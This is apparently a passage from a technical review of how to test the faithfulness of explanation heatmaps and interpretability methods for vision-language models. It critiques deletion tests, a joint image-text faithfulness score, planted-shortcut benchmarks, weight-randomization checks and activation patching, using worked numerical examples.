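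In some VLM tests, deletion has almost no effect. When Bousselham and colleagues tested DEX-AR and other methods, they replaced up to 90% of an image's pixels with an average color and measured perplexity, which rises as the reference answer becomes less likely. They divided each value by the perplexity for the original image, so the area under the curve would be 0.90 if deletion changed nothing. For LLaVA-1.5 on questions about photographs, the areas for eight methods ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. On average, deleting each method's highest-ranked pixels barely changed the answer's probability, although large effects in opposite directions could have canceled out. The effect was clearer when the model classified ImageNet photographs, where the areas ranged from 1.24 to 2.31.

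Ky and colleagues take such flat curves as evidence that the test itself fails for VLMs. In their example, they pair a photograph with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and use a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation, yet the deletion curve stays nearly flat.

They explain this with an extreme case in which either the image or the text alone is enough for the model to be certain. Deleting any part of the image then leaves the probability at 1. The deletion area is therefore 1, the worst possible score, even for a perfect heatmap. The insertion area is also 1, the best possible score, even for a random heatmap.

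To look for this problem, Ky and colleagues ran eight explanation methods and a random baseline on three small VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. The questions came from RePOPE, which asks whether objects are present, and from CVBench and MMStar, which test visual understanding more broadly. They subtracted each method's deletion area from its insertion area, separately for image and text changes, and ranked the methods by each result.

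They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so each tau corresponds to a number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

| Questions | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.06 | 17 | 19 | 0.92 |
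| RePOPE | 0.22 | 22 | 14 | 0.48 |
| MMStar | 0.50 | 27 | 9 | 0.08 |

### The synergistic faithfulness score

Ky and colleagues conclude that a test must change image and text together. At each step, their method takes the top-ranked share $k$ of the image, $I_k$, and of the text, $T_k$, and calculates the joint term $J$ for those parts. It does this once by deleting them from the complete input and once by adding them to an empty one:

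$$s_{\text{del}}(k)=f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T)$$

$$s_{\text{ins}}(k)=f(I_k,T_k)-f(I_k,\varnothing)-f(\varnothing,T_k)+f(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for a heavily blurred image or text made up of padding tokens. The synergistic faithfulness score is the average of the areas under the two curves. Computing the score with ten steps takes 62 model runs.

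A validation test compared the score with the Shapley interaction index on 200 examples. To make the index computable, the test combined the tokens into eight units. The top-ranked patches formed one unit, the top-ranked words formed another, and the remaining patches and words formed six mixed groups. The rank correlation between the score and the index was 0.92. The score took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index.

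The table gives the average scores and standard deviations for some of the methods across all models and questions.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Relevance traced backward through the model | 0.102 ± 0.13 |
| Rollout | Attention weights combined across layers | 0.101 ± 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a path from a baseline | 0.089 ± 0.12 |
| LLaVA-CAM | Gradients, designed for VLMs | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
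| TAM | Visual token activations, designed for VLMs | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.073 ± 0.10 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods, which they say include AttnLRP and Rollout, are the most faithful. They think the methods designed for VLMs mostly highlight conspicuous objects, whether or not the model combined those objects with the question.

### Whether a flat curve is a failure

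The argument about the tennis racket is circular. A person drew the box to mark where the racket is, and calling it a perfect explanation assumes that the model relied on that region. Petsiuk and colleagues had warned against this assumption with the example of a classifier that recognizes a car from the road beneath it. A box around the car would then be a bad explanation. Similarly, for text, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the words people mark as evidence don't necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

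If the probability of "yes" stays high without the racket, the racket was unnecessary for that answer, and the flat curve is accurate. If the probability is still high after the whole photograph is deleted, the text was probably enough. If it falls only near the end of the deletions, other parts of the scene may have supported the answer.

In the extreme case, the deletion area is 1 for every heatmap, so the perfect heatmap gets the same score as a random one on that question. Averages over many questions can still be informative if some of the answers depend on the image.

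The disagreement between the two rankings is also weaker evidence than it seems. The rankings could differ even if both tests work, because a method could be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. Some of the visual scores were too close to rank. For Qwen2.5-VL on RePOPE, all nine lay between −0.003 and 0.007, with standard deviations of at least 0.07.

Random word orders scored −0.633 on insertion minus deletion for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, which suggests a fault in the experiment. Random orders should average about zero, because both tests then show the model random selections of the same sizes. One possible explanation is that the software reused one random order. RePOPE's questions share almost the same wording, so this would have put the same words first nearly every time.

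### What the joint score rewards

The joint score handles redundancy poorly, even though redundancy was the reason for introducing it. Suppose a small part of the photograph and a few words in the caption contain all the evidence for an answer, and the answer's probability is 0 without any evidence and 1 with enough of it. The formulas then give these approximate scores.

| Evidence the model needs | Heatmap ranks the evidence first | Heatmap ranks the evidence last |
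|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption together | +1 | 0 |
| Either one | −1 | 0 |
| Caption only | 0 | 0 |

When either source alone is enough, deleting both pieces of evidence lowers the probability to 0, while deleting one leaves it at 1, so $s_{\text{del}}=0-1-1+1=-1$. A heatmap that ranks the evidence first therefore scores −1, and one that ranks it last scores about 0. The ordinary deletion test couldn't separate these two heatmaps, but the joint score puts them in the wrong order.

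When the model uses only the caption, all the terms cancel and every heatmap scores 0, including the faithful one, which would give the photograph no credit. The score therefore measures how well an explanation finds positive interactions, and it measures faithfulness only when the answer depends on those interactions.

The correlation of 0.92 doesn't resolve this. The index used the same top-ranked patches and words, the same blur and the same padding tokens, so any masking artifact would affect both calculations. The correlation was 0.90 even for random heatmaps. The comparison shows that the score approximates the eight-unit index well with less computation, but it would show this whether or not the explanations were faithful.

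The differences between the methods are also small. AttnLRP's lead over random is 0.029, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of its scores. That lead is statistically reliable over thousands of questions, but it helps little in choosing a method to explain one answer. The joint term is also the same for every heatmap at each end of the curves, where either nothing or everything is selected. Much of a score such as 0.102 therefore comes from the model and the question rather than the heatmap. An analyst can remove most of this by subtracting the average score of several random heatmaps for the same question.

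### Running the test on a single answer

Before deleting parts of the image, the analyst should test the model once with the whole image hidden and once with all the text hidden except the question. If the model gives the same answer without the photograph because a caption supplies the same information, the analyst can repeat the deletion test without the caption. The photograph is then the main source of evidence, so the deletion curve can fall. Because removing the caption changes the prompt, this repeated test shows whether the heatmap marks visual evidence the model can use, but not whether the model used that evidence when the caption was present.

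The test should use a different baseline from the one that produced the heatmap, and it should include a control that deletes a region of the same shape and size elsewhere in the image. As with edited images, only the difference between the two drops in the model's score supports the heatmap. The analyst should publish the curves as well as the areas under them, because an early drop followed by a plateau can have the same area as a slow, steady decline.

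## Checking against known shortcuts and internal measurements

A deletion test can share the flaws of the explanation it checks. An analyst can get more independent evidence by explaining a model whose way of answering is already known, or by changing values inside a model while leaving the photograph and the prompt intact.

### Training a model on a planted shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize wolves by the snow behind them, so they knew what LIME should highlight. GridVQA-X, by Belsare and colleagues, applies this idea to models that take images and text. A program draws colored shapes on a grid and writes questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" Here the pentagons are the targets and the circle is the anchor. The hardest questions have three anchors.

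Belsare and colleagues trained two copies of MDETR, a transformer that takes an image and a text, on two versions of these pictures. In one version, the program adds decoys, such as blue pentagons to the right of the circle, so the model has to use the spatial relation. If a question has several anchors, each decoy violates the condition for one anchor and meets the others, so a model that ignores any anchor will count too many objects. In the other version, every blue pentagon is left of the circle, so a model can count all the blue pentagons and ignore the rest of the question. This shortcut is always right in pictures without decoys, but only 36% of the time in pictures with them.

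The copy trained with decoys (the spatial model) answered almost every question correctly. The copy trained without them (the shortcut model) got 100% on pictures without decoys and averaged 49% on pictures with them, though the results behind that average varied widely.

| Question about a picture with decoys | Sparse grids | Dense grids |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one kind of object | 100% | 100% |
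| Comparing two counts | 97% | 91% |
| Yes or no, with a spatial relation | 54% | 53% |
| Counting, with a spatial relation | 20% | 3% |

The shortcut model still recognized shapes and colors, but it scored little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations and nearly always miscounted when decoys filled the grid. This is strong evidence that it had learned to match words to objects and ignore their positions.

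### Scoring explanations of the two models

Belsare and colleagues then applied several explanation methods to both models and measured relevance mass, the share of a heatmap's total credit that falls on the targets and anchors. MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP, which scores pairs of words and image patches, scored 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the spatial one. They conclude that MultiViz can't distinguish the models and that MultiSHAP inherently favors the shortcut.

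These averages are weak evidence for either conclusion, because each model was answering questions about its own kind of picture. A heatmap that assigns equal relevance to every blue pentagon and none to anything else would be a faithful explanation of the shortcut model. In a picture with four pentagons, all left of the circle, its relevance mass is 1. If the picture also has four decoys, it scores 0.5. A faithful method could therefore give the shortcut model a higher score. The equal scores for MultiViz could likewise come from different heatmaps. A better reason to distrust MultiViz is that the areas it highlighted most strongly barely overlapped the correct objects. For every type of question, the shared area was at most about 10% of the area covered by either.

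Belsare and colleagues' standard of correctness is also too strict. Moving a decoy from the right of the circle to the left raises the correct count by one. The spatial model has to use the decoys' positions to exclude them, so an explanation that gives them some credit may be accurate. Belsare and colleagues call any such credit "verifiably unfaithful" because, they argue, changing a decoy can't change the answer. They therefore count it as a failure that MultiSHAP highlighted the decoys when it explained the spatial model.

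A fairer test would compare explanations of both models on the same picture with decoys. Erasing one decoy should lower the shortcut model's count by one and leave the spatial model's count unchanged, which the analyst can confirm by running both models. A good explanation method should then give that decoy much more credit in the shortcut model than in the spatial one. Belsare and colleagues set nearly this requirement, but the averages for MultiViz and MultiSHAP don't test it.

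### Whether a shortcut can involve real interaction

EMAP measures how well a model performs when interactions between image and text are removed. It attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to these interactions, and Belsare and colleagues say that it "hallucinates synergy" in this case. But matching words to objects requires both inputs, as a constructed example with two pictures and two questions shows. The numbers are the probability of "yes".

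| | Picture of a red square | Picture of a blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is there a red square?"** | 1 | 0 |
| **"Is there a blue circle?"** | 0 | 1 |

Every row, every column and the whole table average 0.5, so EMAP's formula replaces each value with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The entire difference between "yes" and "no" comes from interaction, although neither question involves a spatial relation. The shortcut model's score of 60% may therefore be correct, but it shows that a high interaction score is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

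Belsare and colleagues also require the spatial model's interaction score to rise with the number of anchors. On one group of counting questions, it fell between one anchor and three, from 0.821 to 0.673 with EMAP and from 0.921 to 0.629 with InterSHAP. They treat this as a failure of both methods, but they are assuming that the score should rise. Both scores are shares of a total, so they can fall when the separate effects of image or text grow. More anchors also leave fewer objects to count. With three anchors in a sparse grid, the answer was "1" for 37.2% of the questions in this group, so a model could more often guess the answer from the wording.

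Results for MDETR may not apply to generative VLMs either. When the question named both color and shape and had one anchor, Qwen3-VL-30B counted correctly only 20% of the time in sparse grids and 14% in dense ones, so explanations of its answers on these questions would mostly explain wrong answers.

### Randomizing a model's weights

An older check compares a trained model with one that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers and made the heatmaps again. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. They randomized the layers both cumulatively, starting at the output, and one at a time. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a second network on the shuffled labels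 until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of the original network.

Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces the output back through the network and discards negative values, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without having learned anything. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had become random. The ranking of the scores by size also stayed similar, but when their signs were included, the correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a random network's heatmap for a real explanation.

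Similarity measures can mislead in the same way for perturbation methods. According to *qZACH-ViT* (2026), RISE heatmaps of a medical image classifier had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 before and after randomization, even though the ranking of the patches and the set of top patches had changed. This is likely because each RISE score is an average over many masks, so all the scores lie close to the overall average. For example, if four regions score 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 before randomization and 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 afterward, the ranking is reversed but the cosine similarity is still 0.996. An analyst should therefore compare rankings or subtract the average score before computing cosine similarity.

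*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that the test's outcome also varies with how the random weights are drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that it varies with the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. In that version, each picture contains two objects, and separate models learn to recognize one or the other. The heatmaps highlighted the object that each model had learned to recognize. This version is closer to the GridVQA-X design because it compares two trained models that rely on different things.

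Passing the weight-randomization test is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, as Sarpong and Commey note. Perturbation methods pass easily because they calculate their scores from the model's outputs, which random weights change completely. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), all the methods tested on a small network passed, including several based on Shapley values.

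The weight-randomization test can't detect missingness bias. A ResNet mistakes black masking squares for a crossword because it has learned what crosswords look like. Randomizing the weights erases everything it has learned, so even a heatmap that consists entirely of masking artifacts will change and pass the test.

### Copying internal values between runs

Activation patching measures which internal values affect an answer. Suppose a VLM answers "left" when asked where a cup is in relation to a plate, and "right" for the mirror image of the same photograph. The procedure has four steps:

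1. Run the model on the mirrored photograph and save the values it computes for every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the original photograph, but at one layer replace the values of some tokens with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "left" toward "right".

The tokens to replace might be all the image tokens, all the tokens of the question, or only the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, express the result as a restoration score:

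$$\text{restoration}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{mirrored}}-p_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of "right" in one run. If $p$ is 0.02 for the original photograph, 0.92 for the mirrored one and 0.65 after patching, the score is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* instead uses the difference between the logits of the two answers.

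Attention blocking cuts chosen connections between tokens. It sets their attention scores to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights, so the blocked weights become zero and the others grow to sum to 1. If the model still answers correctly when the last token can't attend to the image tokens, it didn't need that direct connection.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Salazar and colleagues used both techniques on three VLMs, mainly Qwen3-VL-4B. The tasks were naming an object, describing the relation between two objects, and locating an object. For the two spatial tasks with photographs, they paired each photograph with its mirror image, which avoids painted-over or noisy inputs. They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly on both images.

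One test replaced the values of all the question tokens at every layer, so that the question tokens carried information from one picture and the image tokens from another. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer matched the picture represented in the question tokens.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91% |
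| Position of one object | 0% | 90% |

Salazar and colleagues conclude that visual information reaches the answer by two routes. When the model names an object, the information goes directly from the image tokens to the last token. When the model describes a relation, the information goes from the image tokens to the question tokens, and then to the last token. The route for locating an object depends on the picture. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the question tokens important for naming objects as well, but paraphrases did not change the route.

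Attention blocking seemed to contradict the result for naming objects. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, accuracy on photographs rose by 1.4 points instead of falling. To see whether the model had switched to the other route, they gave it a picture of random noise and inserted the question-token values from a run on the real photograph. They repeated this with black and white pictures. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer.

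| Task, with photographs | Noise | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Relation between two objects | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Position of one object | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

The question tokens evidently contain enough information to name most objects, even though the model does not use it when the image tokens indicate a different answer. This is the same redundancy as when a caption and a photograph are each sufficient, but inside the network. Patching between two real pictures gives better evidence of what the model normally does than blocking one route, which shows what the model can do without that route.

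Salazar and colleagues' claim that the results are robust to the choice of corruption holds for relations and positions, where the three columns differ by less than a point, but not for naming objects. There, the model got 14 fewer of the 144 photographs right with noise than with black, possibly because noise disrupts later processing more than a plain color does. An analyst who used only noise would have underestimated how much information the question tokens contain.

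Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fit the account less well. Salazar and colleagues report that this model, like the others, names objects by the direct route. Yet when they blocked the flow of information from the image to the question tokens, its accuracy on drawn shapes dropped from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with a black picture. If the direct route were enough, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the question tokens contribute something that patching did not detect, or blocking so many connections disrupted the model in some other way.

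### How the choice of patch affects the result

Activation patching has a version of the baseline problem, because the analyst must choose which values to replace and where the replacements come from. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs with pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. They took internal values from a run on an ordinary yellow banana and inserted them into the run on the blue one. Replacing only the last token's values, a common practice with text-only models, switched the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0 to 1% of cases, while replacing all the tokens' values at the same layer switched it in 60 to 84%. An analyst who had patched only the last token might have concluded that the layer was irrelevant.

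Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute almost the entire effect to the image tokens, because text tokens alone switched at most 2% of the answers. But for Qwen2-VL-7B, image tokens alone switched 57% and all tokens together switched 82%. The text tokens, or their combination with the image tokens, must account for the other 25 percentage points. Patching one group of tokens at a time can miss joint effects, as can covering one region at a time.

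The source of the replacement values can change which layers seem important. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of making a second input for BLIP, an earlier VLM. One added random noise to the image's internal values. The other used a different photograph that changed one element, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. With noise, only the last of the network's feed-forward layers seemed to matter, while with the photographs, the middle layers did. Pairs made with an image generator gave much the same result as the photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the photographs more reliable than noise, partly because other studies had also found the middle layers important.

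*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, adding enough to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance and then restoring one component at a time. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) instead keeps an image with an unusual property and changes only the prompt, which asks the model to answer either from the image or from prior knowledge. This suits studying how a model chooses between the two, but it can't show which part of the image mattered.

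Information can also remain inside a model after it has stopped affecting the answer. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, made VLMs answer wrongly by blurring or darkening photographs or adding noise. They then inserted image-token values from the clear photograph at different layers. This often restored the right answer in early layers, but no longer did so beyond a certain depth. In the five models where they also trained a simple classifier on the internal values, it could still extract the relevant information from those later layers. A classifier can therefore show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

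A software error can also look like a negative result, for example if the code never inserts the saved values. Bhutani and colleagues guard against this with two checks. Setting the values at each location to zero must change at least one answer, and inserting all the clean values at the first location must reproduce the clean answer.

### Internal states that never occur naturally

A patched model can be in a state that no ordinary input would produce, even if every inserted value comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a network state made of two numbers. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the center, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center.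 Grant and colleagues also measured departures from natural states in three common techniques for studying networks.

Such a state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a small network has three units and outputs class A if any of them is active. Real examples of A activate the first or the second unit, and the two examples of class B activate none. When Grant and colleagues add the average difference between A and B to each B example, the network outputs A both times. But in one of the two cases, the change activates only the third unit, which no real example of A does, so the output doesn't show that this difference captures how the network recognizes A.

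Some unnatural states are harmless. The difference may not affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on the claim the analyst is making. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far the patched states are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also trained one patching technique with a penalty for unnatural states, which brought the states closer to natural ones without reducing the technique's accuracy. They acknowledge that this only lowers the risk.

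*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, measures how far each patched state is from the average of ordinary runs, relative to the usual spread of those runs. By default, it flags distances above 2. This threshold can flag ordinary states, because the distances grow with the number of values in a state. An ordinary state with 4,096 independent values is typically about 64 from the average. A threshold based on the distances measured for some ordinary runs is safer.

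Salazar and colleagues' experiments reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In the mirrored pairs, each token's values come from a realistic picture, but the image tokens then represent a cup on the left while the question tokens represent one on the right, a contradiction that a single photograph wouldn't produce. Attention blocking can also create unnatural states.

### When agreement between methods counts

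Masking an image and patching a network's internal states can both mislead, but usually for different reasons. Suppose masking artifacts make a heatmap wrong in 20% of cases, and unnatural internal states make a patching result wrong in 20% (invented numbers). If the errors are independent, both methods are wrong in only 4% of cases, and even then they may identify different regions. If both errors come from the same black rectangle, both methods could be wrong in as many as 20% of cases, and their agreement would provide no additional evidence.

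An analyst might make a heatmap by covering parts of the tennis photograph with black squares and find that the racket ranks highest. To check this, the analyst could patch the racket's tokens with values from a run on a photograph of the same player with an empty hand. If the probability of "yes" falls again, the racket's high ranking is unlikely to be an artifact of the black squares. Values from a run on the blacked-out photograph would make a poor check because the black area would affect both results. A weak patching effect would not prove the heatmap wrong, since neighboring tokens may also carry information about the racket.

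Bhutani and colleagues give an extreme example of tests that can't confirm each other. One test inserts image-token values from a run on a blurred photograph into a run on the clear one. The other inserts text-token values from the clear run into the blurred run. Both leave the network with blurred image tokens and clear text tokens, even though they insert values in opposite directions. The remaining layers then perform the same calculation, so the results always match.

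They also compared patching with attention blocking, using each to estimate the layer after which the model no longer needs the image tokens. The estimates for LLaVA agreed to within two layers, and the comparison for Qwen2-VL was inconclusive. For Gemma 4 12B, the estimates were about four layers apart on one benchmark, with some uncertainty, and showed no separation on another. The methods can disagree without either being wrong, because blocking tests whether a connection is necessary, while patching tests whether the copied values can change the answer.

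### Checks for each level of access

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that with many of the best multimodal models, outsiders can only submit inputs and receive outputs. They typically do this through an API, an interface that a company provides to its model. The checks an analyst can run depend on how much access they have.

| Access | Checks that become possible |
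|---|---|
| Text answers through an API | Matched pictures, decoys, inputs with a known source for the answer |
| Output probabilities as well | Shifts in the output that don't change the answer |
| The model's weights | Activation patching, attention blocking, weight randomization |
| Weights and the means to train | Paired models with and without a planted shortcut |

An analyst with only an API can still use pictures like those in GridVQA-X. A program that draws the whole scene can add one blue pentagon on the wrong side of the circle without leaving the traces that an image editor might. If the VLM's count regularly rises by one, the model is probably counting pentagons regardless of position. Adding a green star in the same place is a useful control, because any extra shape might disturb the count. Changes in the count are more informative than accuracy, since current VLMs often miscount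 such pictures.

The analyst can also write inputs for which only one part can supply the answer. They could put an invented name in a caption and ask what the player is called, or print a made-up code word on a sign in the photograph and ask what the sign says. The same perturbation scheme that will later explain the real answer should give the caption far more credit than the photograph in the first case, and highlight the sign in the second. The question may also get a lot of credit because it determines the kind of answer. A scheme that fails these easy cases is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones. Passing them is weaker evidence of reliability, because real questions often have several possible sources for the answer.

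The analyst can also apply the perturbation scheme to an open VLM and compare the explanations with activation patching results from the same model. This can reveal a bad baseline or segments that are too small before the analyst pays for thousands of runs on a commercial model. The commercial model may still use different internal mechanisms or respond differently to the same masks.
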